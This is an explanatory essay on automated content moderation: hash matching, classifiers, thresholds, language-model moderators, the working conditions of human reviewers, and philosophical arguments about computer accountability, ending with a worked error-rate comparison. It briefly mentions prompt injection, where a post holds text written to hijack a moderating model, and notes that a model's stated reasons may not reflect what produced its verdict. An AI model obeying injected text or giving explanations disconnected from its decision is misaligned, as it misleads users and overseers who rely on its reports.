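# Automated content moderation: whether machines can be more reliable than human moderators, and who is morally responsible for their decisions

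## What is content moderation, and how do people and machines share the work?

Content moderation is deciding whether a post or an account breaks a platform's rules or the law, and what to do about it. A platform can delete the post, show it to fewer people, cover it with a warning screen, suspend the account, or do nothing. Nearly every service that lets strangers publish to one another moderates content, from Facebook and TikTok to small hobby forums run by volunteers. Moderation is automated when software makes the decision, even if a person checks the decision later. Reviewers are the people, paid or unpaid, who make individual decisions.

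Software has long been part of content moderation. The Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), a digital-rights group, traces its use from spam filters and lists of banned words, through digital fingerprints of known abuse images, to the machine-learning systems that Facebook began to describe publicly in 2017. When the pandemic suddenly reduced the number of human reviewers in 2020, platforms relied more on software, and they continued to do so after the emergency ended. According to *It is not enough to give your moderation rules to ChatGPT* (Neumann, Turk and colleagues, 2026), machine-learning systems are now the first line of moderation on almost all the major platforms, while people mostly handle edge cases, appeals and the labelling of training data.

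Part of the reason is that most posts are harmless and the rules are long. In *Can Foundation Models Moderate Online Content?*, Majumdar, Paul and colleagues (2026) drew 1,000 random posts from Bluesky, a social network whose posts and moderation labels are public, and judged that 2.7% broke the rules. Anyone who checks every post therefore spends nearly all their time on harmless material. The researchers also counted about 3,000 words in Bluesky's policy and more than 26,000 in Meta's, which is a lot to keep in mind while judging a single post.

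### From upload to appeal

Suppose someone uploads a photograph of an injured man at a demonstration, with an angry caption about the police. Platforms differ, but a large one may put the post through most of the steps below.

The first check compares the file with files the platform already knows. A program computes a hash from the file, a short string of characters that serves as its fingerprint. TSPA's *Common Automation Models*, a guide from the Trust & Safety Professional Association, distinguishes two kinds. A cryptographic hash changes completely if a single pixel changes, so it finds only exact copies. A perceptual hash changes only a little when the picture changes a little, so it also finds resized or cropped copies. According to Microsoft, PhotoDNA, a widely known perceptual hashing tool, turns an image into greyscale, divides it into a grid and assigns a number to each square.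 The program then compares those numbers with the numbers for known illegal images.

People do all the judging before this step. Analysts at the National Center for Missing and Exploited Children (NCMEC), the US clearinghouse for reports of child sexual abuse online, examine an image at least three times before its hash goes on the shared list. By the end of 2025, according to NCMEC's *2025 CyberTipline Report*, it was sharing more than 12.1 million hashes with 78 companies. The method suits this material because, according to TSPA, there is effectively no context in which a known abuse image may stay up. It suits news footage badly, because a clip of an execution can be propaganda on one account and evidence of a war crime on another but have the same hash on both.

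The photograph from the demonstration is new, so it isn't on any list and goes on to a classifier, a program that sorts posts into categories and gives each one a score. To build a classifier, a platform collects posts and has reviewers mark each one, for instance as "abusive" or "not abusive". Engineers then train the program, which means adjusting its internal numbers until its outputs come close to the reviewers' marks. The trained classifier therefore approximates past decisions, including the mistaken ones.

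Meta's *How enforcement technology works* (2022) describes one model that predicts whether a post is, say, hate speech, and a separate system that acts on the prediction by deleting the post, demoting it or sending it to a reviewer. The second system acts when the model's score for a post passes a threshold, and different actions can have different thresholds. *An Advocate's Guide to Automated Content Moderation* (Kayyali, 2025) describes hate-speech classifiers that send a post to a reviewer at a lower score and remove it automatically only at a very high one. If a graphic-violence classifier worked the same way, with thresholds of 0.6 and 0.95, a photograph that scored 0.7 would go to a reviewer.

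Some platforms now use a large language model for that closer look. These models are general-purpose systems trained on vast quantities of text and often images. The model receives the post and the written policy, and returns the rule that the post breaks, if any. In 2025, OpenAI released gpt-oss-safeguard, a model built for this purpose, which takes whatever policy a developer supplies and produces a label with an explanation. *Large Language Models in the Abuse Detection Pipeline* (Kath, Badhe and colleagues, 2026), a survey by engineers at Google, reports that running such a model on every post is often too slow and too expensive for a large platform. It is usually used for grey areas, such as sarcasm or complicated harassment, that smaller and faster models get wrong.

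If the case is still doubtful, it goes to a human reviewer. Bluesky's division of labour suggests which cases these tend to be. Software applies its labels for pornography, nudity, graphic media and self-harm, while human moderators apply those for rudeness, intolerance and threats, which depend heavily on who is speaking to whom. The reviewer opens the photograph, perhaps with a machine-written summary of the evidence, and picks an action from a menu.

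If the reviewer removes the post, the platform notifies the user who posted it, ideally naming the rule it broke. Kath and colleagues also see a use for language models in drafting these explanations. The user can appeal, and a second reviewer or another program then looks at the post again. At Meta, people still make the final decision on appeals against the loss of an account, according to Meta's *Transforming content enforcement with AI* (2026).

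### Learning from decisions, or following instructions

The classifier and the language model may return the same verdict on the photograph, but they apply the policy differently. The classifier learns it only indirectly, from thousands of labelled posts. If the company redefines harassment, reviewers have to produce new labels before engineers can retrain the classifier. Palla, Redondo García and colleagues (2025) note in *Policy-as-Prompt* that going back over the old data is often impractical. A language model receives the policy itself in its prompt (the text given to it as input), so the company can change the definition by editing a paragraph.

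A prompt is convenient, but an ambiguous sentence in it can affect every decision the model makes. With thousands of labels, one reviewer's misreading of the policy tends to have little effect. Palla and colleagues, who work at Spotify, also collect earlier experiments in which trivial changes, such as replacing paragraphs with bullet points or changing capitalisation, altered what language models produced. Neumann and colleagues identify two further weaknesses. The platform's instructions rank below those of the company that built the model, so a rule that looks absolute may be overridden. A post can also contain text written to hijack the model, which is known as prompt injection.

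In practice the two approaches overlap. Meta trains its moderating language models on past decisions by human reviewers, according to The Decoder's *Meta employees warn AI moderation rollout is too fast*, which summarises reporting by the Financial Times. Past decisions can also go in the prompt. Majumdar and colleagues tested this on Bluesky posts, giving models either the full policy or ten typical past decisions for each label. The best model, Google's Gemini 3.5, did almost equally well either way, though the examples made a smaller open model about six and a half times slower.

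The amount of detail in the prompt made more of a difference. Models flagged roughly twice as many posts when given only the names and short definitions of the labels as they did once the researchers added the specific rules and exceptions. The wording of a prompt can therefore change how readily a system acts, as a threshold does in a classifier, and whoever writes the prompt may not realise this.

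### Three decisions and two kinds of mistake

What happens to the photograph depends on three decisions, which different people usually make. The first is what the rule on graphic violence should say, which policy specialists decide at a company and moderators decide in a self-governing community. The second is where to set the threshold. The third is how the rule applies to this post, which a reviewer or a program decides.

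Outsiders are least likely to notice the decision about where to set the threshold. In January 2025 Mark Zuckerberg announced that Meta would tune its filters to require "much higher confidence before taking down content" (quoted in Kayyali). Such a change can leave the rules as they are, but it determines what happens to every post whose score lies between the old threshold and the new one. Automation has mostly taken over the third decision, applying the rules to individual posts. When software removes a post, people have normally written the rule and chosen the threshold beforehand.

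The software can make two kinds of error. A wrongful removal, or false positive, occurs when it acts against content that breaks no rule. TSPA mentions a case in which Facebook's system mistook pictures of onions for naked body parts. A missed violation, or false negative, occurs when the software leaves rule-breaking content up.

An example from Meta shows the tradeoff in deciding how closely images must match before a platform removes them. One image carries a misleading headline about public health. A second is a screenshot of the first, with the computer's menu bar along the top. A third looks almost identical, but someone has changed two words and the headline is now true. Matching that is too strict misses the screenshot, while matching that is too loose deletes the accurate version and, at Meta's scale, millions of harmless posts.

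Raising a classifier's threshold for removing content leads to fewer wrongful removals but more missed violations, and lowering it does the reverse. A better classifier can reduce both errors at once. Without one, people have to decide which error is worse for each kind of content, and they can't settle that by measurement.

### Who the reviewers are

Most large platforms outsource review to firms such as Accenture, Concentrix, Telus Digital and Teleperformance, which concentrate the jobs in lower-wage countries. UNI Global Union's *The People Behind the Screens* reports that these firms employ the reviewers, but the platforms largely determine the training, review policies, tools and performance measures. The platforms' own staff write policy and handle the hardest or most consequential cases. Volunteers run many smaller communities, where they draft the rules, argue over borderline cases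 and know the members. Neumann and colleagues consider that knowledge part of moderation, and expect a community to lose some of it if it hands enforcement to a model.

Chatterjee, Gupta and Thomas interviewed 16 commercial moderators in India for *To let content be or not be* (2025). The moderators usually reviewed around 1,500 items in an eight-hour shift, or one every 15 to 20 seconds, under extensive guidelines that platforms often treat as trade secrets, according to the University of Queensland's *Judgement call* (2025). Chatterjee watched by screen-sharing as they took the quick items first and left the complicated ones. On some platforms, removing a post took two steps and making it less visible took four. This made moderators more likely to remove posts and led to wrongful removals.

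Sixteen interviews are too few to show how common this is, but accounts from elsewhere are similar. A moderator quoted in IHRB's *Content moderation is a new factory floor of exploitation* described handling 700 to 1,000 cases a shift at 7 to 12 seconds each. These figures are better read as an impression of pace, since even a thousand cases at twelve seconds each would take less than three and a half hours. In AlgorithmWatch's *How Algorithmic Systems Govern Kenya’s Content Moderators* (2026), workers in Nairobi said that software scores them on tasks per hour, accuracy and decision speed, and that these scores affect their bonuses, shifts and contract renewals. In UNI Global Union's interviews, many reviewers said productivity bonuses made up as much as half of their pay, and many watched videos at double or triple speed. The union campaigns for these workers and has an interest in highlighting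 the worst cases, but pay that depends so heavily on speed probably affects judgement.

Much of the material is also violent or sexual, and many reviewers sign agreements that forbid them to discuss it even with their families, as UN News (2026) reports. Comparisons with machines should take into account that human moderators on large platforms seldom have time to think carefully and consult the whole policy. The basis for comparison is also changing, since Meta has already moved a large share of its review work to language models.

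### Who answers for a decision

When the photograph comes down wrongly, the person who posted it may want someone to answer for the mistake, which can mean several things.

To be morally responsible for an outcome is to be an appropriate target of praise, blame or a demand for amends for it. A reviewer who recognises a credible threat but leaves it up to keep her hourly review count high is morally responsible, at least in part, for what the threatened person goes through. Accountability is the obligation to explain a decision to others and face consequences for it. A volunteer who bans a forum member is accountable if the other moderators can demand her reasons, reverse the ban and remove her from the team. Legal liability is exposure to a legal penalty or a claim for compensation. US law requires companies to report suspected child sexual abuse material to the National Center for Missing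 & Exploited Children (NCMEC) once they become aware of it, and companies that knowingly fail to report it can be fined.

These often don't coincide. The reviewers in Nairobi face consequences for disputed calls but have little opportunity to contest their scores, so their accountability is incomplete. And if a reviewer gets a hard case wrong in fifteen seconds, some of the blame may belong to whoever set that time limit.

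Automated moderation raises questions of reliability and responsibility. The first is whether software makes fewer mistakes than human reviewers, and how anyone would know. The second is who must answer for the mistakes it does make. Meta applies a standard of reliability when it says it will move to AI-first enforcement only where a system has consistently outperformed the existing ones in all its tests. Neumann and colleagues argue that language models should only assist human decisions, because a model cannot take accountability for its outputs. Their objection would apply even if the model made half as many errors as a reviewer, since a person whose photograph was wrongly removed would still need someone to explain the decision and put it right. But a reviewer who must give reasons for every removal may still be wrong more often than the program that could replace her.

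## If a computer can never be held accountable, must it never decide?

Long before platforms used language models as moderators, people argued that a computer should not make decisions because it cannot answer for them. The best-known version appears in a photograph of a printed page, which most people who share it attribute to a 1979 IBM training course. The page reads "A computer can never be held accountable" and, underneath, "Therefore a computer must never make a management decision".

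Little about the page is certain. Willison (2025), in *A computer can never be held accountable*, traced the image to a February 2017 tweet, whose author said that the page came from internal training in 1979. According to a Twitter reply to Willison, someone had found it while going through their father's work documents. The owner later wrote that a flood had destroyed it in 2019. An archivist at IBM searched the company's collection several times without finding a copy. The lack of an archived copy is weak evidence of a hoax, because branch offices apparently often produced documents that nobody archived, but it means that the date and attribution depend on one person's account.

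Set out in full, the argument needs a premise that the page leaves out:

1. Nobody can ever hold a computer accountable.
2. Whoever or whatever makes a management decision must be the one whom others can hold accountable for it.
3. Therefore a computer must never make a management decision.

Only the first and last of these appear on the page. The missing premise, that whoever makes a decision must also be the one held accountable for it, is far from obvious. A forum owner who installs a spam filter answers to the members for the posts it wrongly deletes, even though the filter selected them. A weaker premise would be that every management decision needs someone who can be held accountable for it. Since a computer can't be held accountable, that premise rules out computer decisions only when no person can be held accountable for them.

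There is still some reason to hold whoever makes a decision accountable for it. Thompson (1985), in *Empowering Automatic Decision-Making Systems*, observed that a judge's responsibility for a ruling influences the ruling. Someone who will have to defend a decision may well read the file twice. But the reviewers in Nairobi, whose bonuses depend partly on how fast they work, also face consequences for their decisions, and those consequences push them to hurry. Personal accountability probably improves decisions only when the person deciding has the time and means to act on it.

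It is also unclear whether removing a post is a management decision. *Responsibility and Automated Decision-Making* (Blog of the APA, 2023), which takes the IBM page as its starting point, accepts that software can be useful for tedious, routine decisions with clear and consistent criteria. Its concern is with high-stakes decisions. Content moderation involves both kinds, sometimes within the same hour.

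### Correct decisions on unacceptable grounds

Joseph Weizenbaum, the MIT computer scientist who wrote the 1960s chatbot ELIZA, had an objection that doesn't depend on accountability. In a passage from his 1976 book *Computer Power and Human Reason*, quoted in *The Limits of Computation* (Berry, 2023), he argued that people ought not to give computers tasks such as making judicial decisions and psychiatric judgements. He granted that computers can do these tasks and that some of their answers might be "correct", but objected that they would always reach them "on bases no human being should be willing to accept".

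If he was right, better accuracy would not help. Suppose a classifier flags posts as abusive mainly because they come from new accounts late at night. Even if it were right nine times in ten, a user could still object that posting late at night is no reason to delete what she wrote.

Weizenbaum had raised a related worry in 1972. He wrote that when no human is responsible any longer for "what the machine says", people have no basis for challenging it. To appeal a moderation decision, a user has to argue with somebody about the reasons for it. A user who receives only a verdict cannot do this, even if the verdict is right.

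### Competence as a matter of evidence

The philosopher James Moor answered Weizenbaum in *Are There Decisions Computers Should Never Make?* (1979), where he first considers whether computers make decisions at all. In a narrow sense, making a decision is just selecting a course of action, as when someone picks a card. In a broad sense, it includes the work before the selection, such as finding and comparing the options. Moor thought that computers already made decisions in the broad sense, and his example was Arthur Samuel's checkers program. The program looked a few moves ahead, scored each resulting position with a formula, and adjusted the formula with experience, until it beat a human champion. It wasn't conscious of deciding, but people aren't conscious of many of their own decisions either, for instance when they drive through heavy traffic while thinking about something else.

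Moor thought that people who say a computer's users make its decisions are confusing the ability to decide with the power to decide. Many people are able to make presidential decisions, but only the person elected has the power to. Likewise, a computer may have the ability to decide, but people choose whether to give it the power. Moor insisted on the word "decision" because people who refuse to use it may overlook how much control they are handing over.

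Moor thought that how well computers decide has to be investigated task by task. Logic sets some limits. No computer program can determine, for every possible program, whether that program will eventually stop. But people can't do this either, so the useful question is how computers compare with people. In 1979 Moor thought the answer was unknown for most intellectual tasks. He rejected the confidence of the AI pioneers Herbert Simon and Allen Newell, who had predicted in 1958 that machines would soon handle the whole range of problems that people do. He also rejected the philosopher Hubert Dreyfus's forecast that further significant progress was extremely unlikely. His position allows for computers to get better at a task. He remarked that they are not good punsters, but that example is now dated, because platforms use language models for the sarcasm that their smaller systems misread.

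For Moor, the evidence of competence is the record of past decisions and the justifications given for them. How much weight each deserves depends on the standards that apply. Under clear standards, anyone can classify each decision as correct or incorrect. If a bettor regularly picks winning horses, it hardly matters whether he can explain his choices. Under fuzzy standards, some decisions can't easily be classified this way. Nobody can count how many "correct" grades a professor has given, but a colleague can read the reasons for particular grades and judge whether they hold up. The fuzzier the standards, the more the justifications matter. They also matter under clear standards when there is no record or people don't trust it.

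Moor's example of a computer working under fuzzy standards was MYCIN, a program that advised doctors on which antimicrobial drugs to give. MYCIN had more than 200 rules, each linking a set of conditions to a conclusion, and it could explain how it had arrived at its advice. Experts disagreed about some treatments, so there could be no clear-cut record of its successes and failures. In a preliminary evaluation, experts found its recommendations acceptable in 75% of cases. Examining a program's internal workings can provide further evidence of its competence, but Moor did not consider this essential, since people judge one another's competence without such an examination.

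Moor used this to answer Weizenbaum. Judges and psychiatrists work under fuzzy standards, so he argued that we should judge whether a computer could do their jobs by looking at its justifications. A program might conceivably support its rulings with detailed precedents and a superb theory of justice. This may never happen, but Weizenbaum had said that the bases for a computer's decisions in these areas must always be unacceptable, and Moor saw no argument for "always". Weizenbaum had also called computers outsiders to human affairs. Moor replied that an outsider may lack information but still be competent, as when a visiting doctor knows more medicine than anyone in the community.

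The reply succeeds against the claim about necessity, but it is less effective against the idea that some tasks lose their point when someone else does them. In *Computers in control*, Kuflik gives the examples of choosing a present for a friend and solving the daily crossword, which a person should do herself even if a computer would do them more reliably. Some moderation may be like this. In a small forum, a quiet word from a volunteer who has known a member for years is partly an act of friendship, and a better-worded message from a program would not replace it. Checking millions of uploads for spam seems to involve nothing similar.

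### A known file and a sarcastic slur

Clear and fuzzy standards both occur in content moderation, and two cases show how differently they work.

One case is a file whose hash is already on a shared list of child abuse images. The software has to determine whether the upload matches an entry. Engineers can test it with exact copies, cropped copies and harmless pictures, and count the mistakes. Whether to trust its decision depends almost entirely on its record in these tests, and the justification ("this file matches that entry") adds little.

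The standard is this clear only because analysts made the difficult judgement when they listed the image. If they listed a harmless picture by mistake, the program would remove every copy of it and still have a perfect matching record. Moor recommended asking, whenever someone cites a computer's decision, exactly what the computer is competent at and how anyone has demonstrated it. He suggested that a company might announce that a computer has decided on a 20% layoff when it has merely identified the fifth of the staff with the least seniority. Similarly, a matching program is competent at comparing files but does not assess whether an image is illegal.

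In the other case, a man insults a woman with a slur, and she later repeats the word in a sarcastic post mocking him. The platform bans slurs but lets people quote them to condemn them. One sensible reviewer might leave her post up because she is the target, while another might remove it because a stranger scrolling past will see only the slur. Neither has obviously misread the policy. A table of correct and incorrect decisions would therefore depend on whose judgement went into it, so any assessment of moderators has to rely more on the justifications they give. A good justification would mention who used the word first, whom she is mocking, and why the exception does or doesn't cover her. One that said only "Contains a prohibited term" would show that the moderator, human or machine, had missed the question of whether the exception applies.

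A language model can write the better justification, but nothing guarantees that it describes what led to the verdict, because the model produces its explanation as further text. MYCIN's explanations drew on the same rules that had produced its advice. The woman can still check whether the language model's stated reasons support removing her post. But neither she nor the platform can safely use those reasons to predict how the model will treat the next sarcastic post, and evidence of competence is supposed to let them do that. For fuzzy cases, then, good justifications are weaker evidence when they come from a language model than when they come from a program like MYCIN.

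### Three maxims and one prohibition

Even if a computer is competent to make a decision, perhaps it should not be the one to make it. Moor examines three rules that might settle this, which he calls "dubious maxims", and finds a counterexample to each.

People's wish to make a decision themselves can be a good reason not to give it to a computer. A computer that told people which shoe to put on first would make their lives worse, however well it chose. But if a computer could diagnose illness so much better than doctors that it saved many lives, people's wish to keep the decision would not be a good enough reason to refuse. Volunteers who enjoy running their own forum have this kind of reason to keep moderating it themselves, but it gets weaker as the harm from their mistakes grows.

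Moor suggests that it could be right to accept somewhat worse decisions from a computer than from people if this spares them boring, time-consuming or dangerous work, such as some factory jobs and prolonged space travel. He wasn't writing about content moderation, but a reviewer who watches violent videos all day fits the description fairly well. One difference is that the reviewers would benefit from the change, while the extra errors would harm users, who would lose permitted posts or see more prohibited ones.

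The maxim he finds most reasonable forbids decisions that people cannot override. As a counterexample, he imagines computers that drive cars far more safely than people do, with accidents rising sharply whenever a passenger takes over. He argues that it would then be better to make overriding impossible. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Computing and Moral Responsibility* summarises a more cautious argument by John Ladd (1989) that people must keep the ability to take back control wherever a computer error could be disastrous.

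Instead of the maxims, Moor proposes treating computer decisions as instruments. For each kind of decision, people should ask whether a computer or a person would better promote what they value. This leads to the one prohibition he accepts, which is that computers should never decide our basic goals and values or their priority. We have no further values by which to check such a decision, and we want computers to work for our ends.

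He thought this excluded very little, since people rarely revise their basic values. In content moderation it may exclude more than he expected. The numerical threshold for removing suspected hate speech sets a priority between values. If a platform let a program adjust its own threshold to maximise the time people spend on the app, the program would set that priority without anyone having considered it.

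Alrawashdeh (2023), in *Moral Responsibility and Decision-making Computers*, distinguishes original decisions from derivative ones. Original decisions require independent thinking, as when a sport's governing body writes the rules, while derivative decisions apply what someone else has decided, as a referee does. She argues that computers may make derivative decisions, but that only moral agents should make original ones, because only moral agents are proper targets of resentment or gratitude. It makes sense to resent a person who punches you, but not a cat that bites you. She believes a computer could become a moral agent only if it were conscious and could feel pain, since otherwise it could not understand why killing or torture is wrong.

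To show how responsibility moves between the two kinds of decision, she describes a nurse who follows hospital guidelines and places a young woman with chest pain low in the queue. The woman has a heart attack while waiting. If the guidelines were flawed, whoever wrote them is responsible. By analogy, a platform's policy staff would be responsible when a program correctly applies a bad rule.

Passing responsibility upwards works less well for the most common complaint about automated moderation, that the program applied a reasonable rule wrongly. The nurse passes responsibility upwards only as long as he follows the guidelines correctly. When a program mistakes onions for nudity, the rule against nudity is not at fault, and the program cannot take the blame that a careless nurse would. Theories of the responsibility gap address who should take it, and whether anybody can. Alrawashdeh also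 concedes that many decisions mix the two kinds. The sarcastic slur is one example, because a moderator who applies the exception to a case its writers never considered is also deciding how far the exception extends.

Moor largely agreed with the IBM page's premise. The computers he had in mind were not persons, and although they caused outcomes, they were not morally or legally responsible for them. "One cannot sue a computer", he wrote. Unlike the IBM page, he concluded from this that people have a continuing responsibility to ask what a computer is competent at and why it is better to use one than a person. He expected economic pressure to discourage them from asking. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy attributes broadly the same position to Ladd, Kuflik and others, who agree that responsible people cannot hand over all responsibility to computers.

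### Can people keep the values and check the competence?

Moor's position depends on people being able to keep the choice of values for themselves and to establish what a computer is competent at, and critics have doubted that people can do either.

Moor concluded that computers should never choose human values and goals. Deborah Johnson (2025), a computer ethicist at the University of Virginia, suggests in *Moor's 'Are There Decisions Computers Should Never Make?'* that keeping computers from doing so isn't possible, because of the nature of values and how they intertwine with computer decision-making.

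Content moderation offers some support. The language models that Majumdar and colleagues tested were much more likely to flag a post when the prompt left out the detailed rules. Nobody had told the models to give protection more weight relative to free expression, so that weighting came from the models themselves. A classifier similarly picks up the priorities of the people who label its training data.

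A defender of Moor could answer that a system can contain values without choosing them. That is fair for the classifier, whose priorities came from people, even if nobody intended them. It is harder to argue for the language model with a short prompt. The best defence may be to have people look at what the computer actually removes, work out which priorities those removals imply, and decide whether they accept them. This would mean giving up the idea that people can settle the values first and then leave the computer to apply them. Moor's idea of continuing responsibility already suggests such a review, but it is much more work than a single prohibition.

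The doubt about competence comes from Henry Thompson, an AI researcher at Edinburgh, who argued in 1985 that no test can adequately establish that a special-purpose system is fit to act alone. Designers specify a system by choosing which features of a situation matter, and they use the same features to describe the situations in which they test it in simulation. The test can therefore show that the system meets its specification, but not that the specification includes everything relevant. Thompson accepts a thermostat because temperature is almost always the only thing that matters in deciding whether the furnace should be on, but most decisions depend on more than one thing. In 1960 an American early-warning system was working as specified when it raised an alert because its radar had picked up echoes from the rising moon.

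Matching files against a list of abuse images is close to what a thermostat does, since hardly any context could make such an image acceptable. Judging a sarcastic slur is the opposite case, because it depends on who is speaking to whom. A classifier can ignore that and still score perfectly on a test set that labels posts by the words they contain.

This argument has three limits. Thompson himself thought that how much risk to tolerate was a moral and political decision, and that automating a power grid was probably worth it. Most moderation errors do far less harm than a missile launch, and platforms can reverse many of them. Platforms also learn from real use, not only from simulation. For example, when a user appeals and explains that she was mocking the man who insulted her, she points out the consideration that the designers left out.

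Finally, his argument was about special-purpose systems. He wrote that people, unlike these systems, can take a normally irrelevant feature into account when it suddenly matters. Language models can do this to some extent. But he thought it almost impossible by definition to test for the ability to cope with the unexpected, and noted that society doesn't really test doctors or judges for it either, but assumes they have it because they are human. Any remaining doubt about testing therefore applies to human reviewers too, although people have had much longer to learn how other people fail.

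### Punishing, giving reasons and correcting

Masley, in *It's much easier to hold computers accountable than it is to hold humans accountable*, thinks the claim that nobody can hold a computer accountable is basically wrong. Companies can record everything a computer does, reprogram it after one mistake, or scrap it for being slightly slow. Treating employees this way would be totalitarian. His example is a Waymo driverless car that ran over a cat in San Francisco. He estimates that human drivers probably run over 75 to 150 times as many animals over the same distance, and many drive off before anyone reads the number plate. The Waymo has cameras, a brand painted on its side, and a company behind it that bad publicity can hurt. He suspects that people who say a computer can't be held accountable mean that nobody can socially punish it, but he sees punishment as only a clumsy way to improve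 behaviour.

Whether he is right depends on what holding someone accountable involves, and at least three different things go by that name.

If accountability means punishment, the IBM page is correct about present computers, because a fine or a public shaming does nothing to a classifier. Alrawashdeh describes what it can mean for a victim to look a wrongdoer in the eye and say "you have wronged me", and how public recognition of a wrong can lead people to start putting it right. A victim may want both without wanting anyone to suffer. A program can provide neither, though an official of the company that runs it could provide at least the recognition. A computer's lack of accountability can therefore matter even to people who don't value punishment for its own sake, although a reader commenting on Masley's essay argues that it shouldn't.

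If accountability means giving reasons, a computer can produce sentences that look like reasons, but they may not explain or justify its decision. Another of Masley's readers points out that a driver's account of an accident may be partly reconstructed but still draws on thoughts the driver had, whereas an AI may invent a plausible story unconnected to its computation. Sparrow and Flenady (2025) argue in *The Testimony Gap* that a machine's "assertions" can justify a belief or an action only where one or more people accept responsibility for them. This objection would apply even if the AI's story were accurate. On this view, a notice that a post "attacks a protected group" gives the user a reason only if somebody at the platform is prepared to accept responsibility for it.

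*Reason Giving Without Reasoners* (2025), a post on the Australian public-law blog AUSPUBLAW, goes further for administrative and legal decisions. It argues mainly that in many cases humans should have to state the rationale for an automated decision, in response to the arguments that applicants and litigants put forward. A private platform is not a court and could hardly do this for every deleted comment, but the demand is easier to defend when someone loses an account their business depends on.

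If accountability means correction, Masley has the stronger argument, at least in principle. A platform can run the photograph of the injured man through the same classifier again and see whether it gets the same score, but it cannot recreate the moment in which a reviewer made a particular decision last March. Once engineers have found a fault in the classifier, one change applies to every later decision, whereas retraining a thousand reviewers takes weeks and works unevenly.

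But "neurosurgery" overstates what engineers can do with learned systems. As Palla and colleagues noted, trivial changes to a prompt's format can alter a language model's output, so an edit that corrects the decision about the sarcastic post may also change decisions about posts that nobody was checking. One of the commenters says that people could be confident in a repair if systems were "built, not grown" and an engineer could find the responsible line of code.

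Correction also needs somebody who wants it. The Waymo car is easy to correct, but it gets corrected because people can see the dead cat, identify the company and pressure the people who run it. When a platform wrongly removes a post, the user knows it has gone, but outsiders usually can't see what it contained. Only the platform holds the logs, so a system that is easy to monitor is an advantage only to those who have access to them. Masley himself says that companies shouldn't use computers to dodge accountability, though he thinks this is generally very hard to do.

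### What managers may not disown

*Automation and Accountability in Decision Support System Interface Design* describes how a computer interface can become a "moral buffer" that lets people distance themselves psychologically from their own actions. Thingelstad (2025), in *A computer can never be held accountable*, wonders whether attempts to make AI appear accountable are themselves a way of sidestepping accountability. An automated notice that begins "our system has determined" may help people avoid accountability, whatever its author intended. The question is becoming more pressing outside moderation as well. Medsker and Virmani (2026), writing about AI agents that delete databases and advise patients, argue that the central issue is now who is accountable when such systems get consequential decisions wrong, rather than whether they are ready to make them.

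One reading of the IBM page fits these worries and withstands Moor's criticism. Nobody can hold a computer accountable, in the sense of demanding reasons it stands behind and making it face the consequences. So when a manager lets a computer select the posts to remove, the decision to remove them is still the manager's. On this reading, the page allows managers to use the computer but not to excuse themselves by blaming it. A platform may let software delete the photograph of the injured man, but if he or the photographer complains, it can't just answer that the computer decided. The people who chose the rule and the threshold, and those who judged the software good enough to apply them, owe the explanation. If they never checked how well the software worked, they owe an explanation for that too.

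This requires managers to do more than sign their names. Kuflik argues that people can reasonably defer to a computer with greater expertise if they keep what he calls background oversight, which means being prepared to review, at least periodically, whether the computer is doing what they authorised it to do, and to revoke its authority if it isn't. He adds that people become more fallible when they rely on programs so heavily that they lose touch with the experience behind those programs. A company that has replaced most of its reviewers with language models might audit the models every month and still have nobody left who could take over the work.

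## How can the reliability of a moderator be measured?

To check how well a moderator works, whether it is a person or a program, an auditor needs a set of posts and a right answer for each. The auditor then counts the violations that the moderator caught, the violations it missed, the permitted posts it left alone and the permitted posts it wrongly removed. Three ratios summarise these counts:

- Sensitivity = violations caught ÷ (violations caught + violations missed)
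- Specificity = permitted posts left alone ÷ (permitted posts left alone + wrongful removals)
- Precision = violations caught ÷ (violations caught + wrongful removals)

Sensitivity, which computer scientists usually call recall, is the share of rule-breaking posts that the moderator catches. Specificity is the share of permitted posts that it leaves alone, and precision is the share of its removals that were right. Wrongful removals lower both specificity and precision, but they often lower precision much more, because the platform has far more permitted posts than caught violations.

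### Two moderators and a million posts

Suppose a platform receives 1,000,000 posts and 2.7% of them break a rule, the share Majumdar and colleagues found in their random sample from Bluesky. That makes 27,000 violations and 973,000 permitted posts. Suppose also that a human team has a sensitivity of 80% and a specificity of 99.5%, while a machine has 90% and 99% (all four figures are invented).

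The team catches 80% of the 27,000 violations, which is 21,600, and misses 5,400. It wrongly removes 0.5% of the 973,000 permitted posts, which is 4,865. Of the 26,465 posts it removes, 21,600 are violations, so its precision is about 82%. The same steps give the figures for the machine.

| | Human team | Machine |
|---|---|---|
| Violations caught | 21,600 | 24,300 |
| Missed violations | 5,400 | 2,700 |
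| Wrongful removals | 4,865 | 9,730 |
| All mistakes | 10,265 | 12,430 |
| Precision | about 82% | about 71% |

The machine misses half as many violations as the team but wrongly removes twice as many posts, and it makes more mistakes in total. Replacing the team with the machine would prevent 2,700 missed violations but cause 4,865 extra wrongful removals, or about 1.8 for each miss prevented. The machine is the better choice if a missed violation is more than about 1.8 times as bad as a wrongful removal. A platform could easily give missed death threats that much weight, but hardly anyone would do so for mild rudeness.

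Preferring the moderator with fewer mistakes also involves a value judgement, because it gives equal weight to posts wrongly left up and posts wrongly removed, as if leaving up a threat were exactly as bad as deleting a harmless joke. A platform that wants to defend its choice of moderator therefore has to defend these weights as well.

The comparison also depends on the machine's threshold. If the machine still caught more than 80% of violations when its threshold was raised enough to reach 99.5% specificity, it would do better than the team under any weighting. A single pair of error rates can't show whether that is possible, so a fair comparison requires testing the machine at several thresholds.

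### When violations are rarer, or more common

Even if sensitivity and specificity stay the same, precision changes with prevalence, the share of posts that break a rule. Suppose only 0.1% of posts do, as may be true of a rare offence. A million posts then contain 1,000 violations. The machine catches 900 of them and wrongly removes 9,990 permitted posts, so its precision is about 8%, compared with about 14% for the team. The machine now catches only 100 more violations than the team but wrongly removes 4,995 more posts, so it is the better choice only if missing a violation is more than about 50 times as bad as wrongly removing a post.

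If half the posts break a rule, the ranking reverses: per million posts, the team would make 102,500 mistakes and the machine only 55,000. The totals are equal when about 4.8% of posts break a rule. An even split hardly exists on real platforms, but it is common in research. *Are Open-Weight LLMs Ready for Social Media Moderation?* (Chou, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) describes earlier tests of language models that used equal numbers of removed and unremoved Reddit comments. With the error rates invented here, a researcher using such a test set would find that the machine makes roughly half as many mistakes as the team, and a platform that then installed it would get more mistakes than before.

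A published precision figure is hard to interpret without the prevalence of violating posts in the test set. Readers who know the sensitivity, the specificity and the prevalence on their own platform can calculate the precision there, provided that the test posts were about as difficult as the ones on their platform.

### Who decides what the right answer was?

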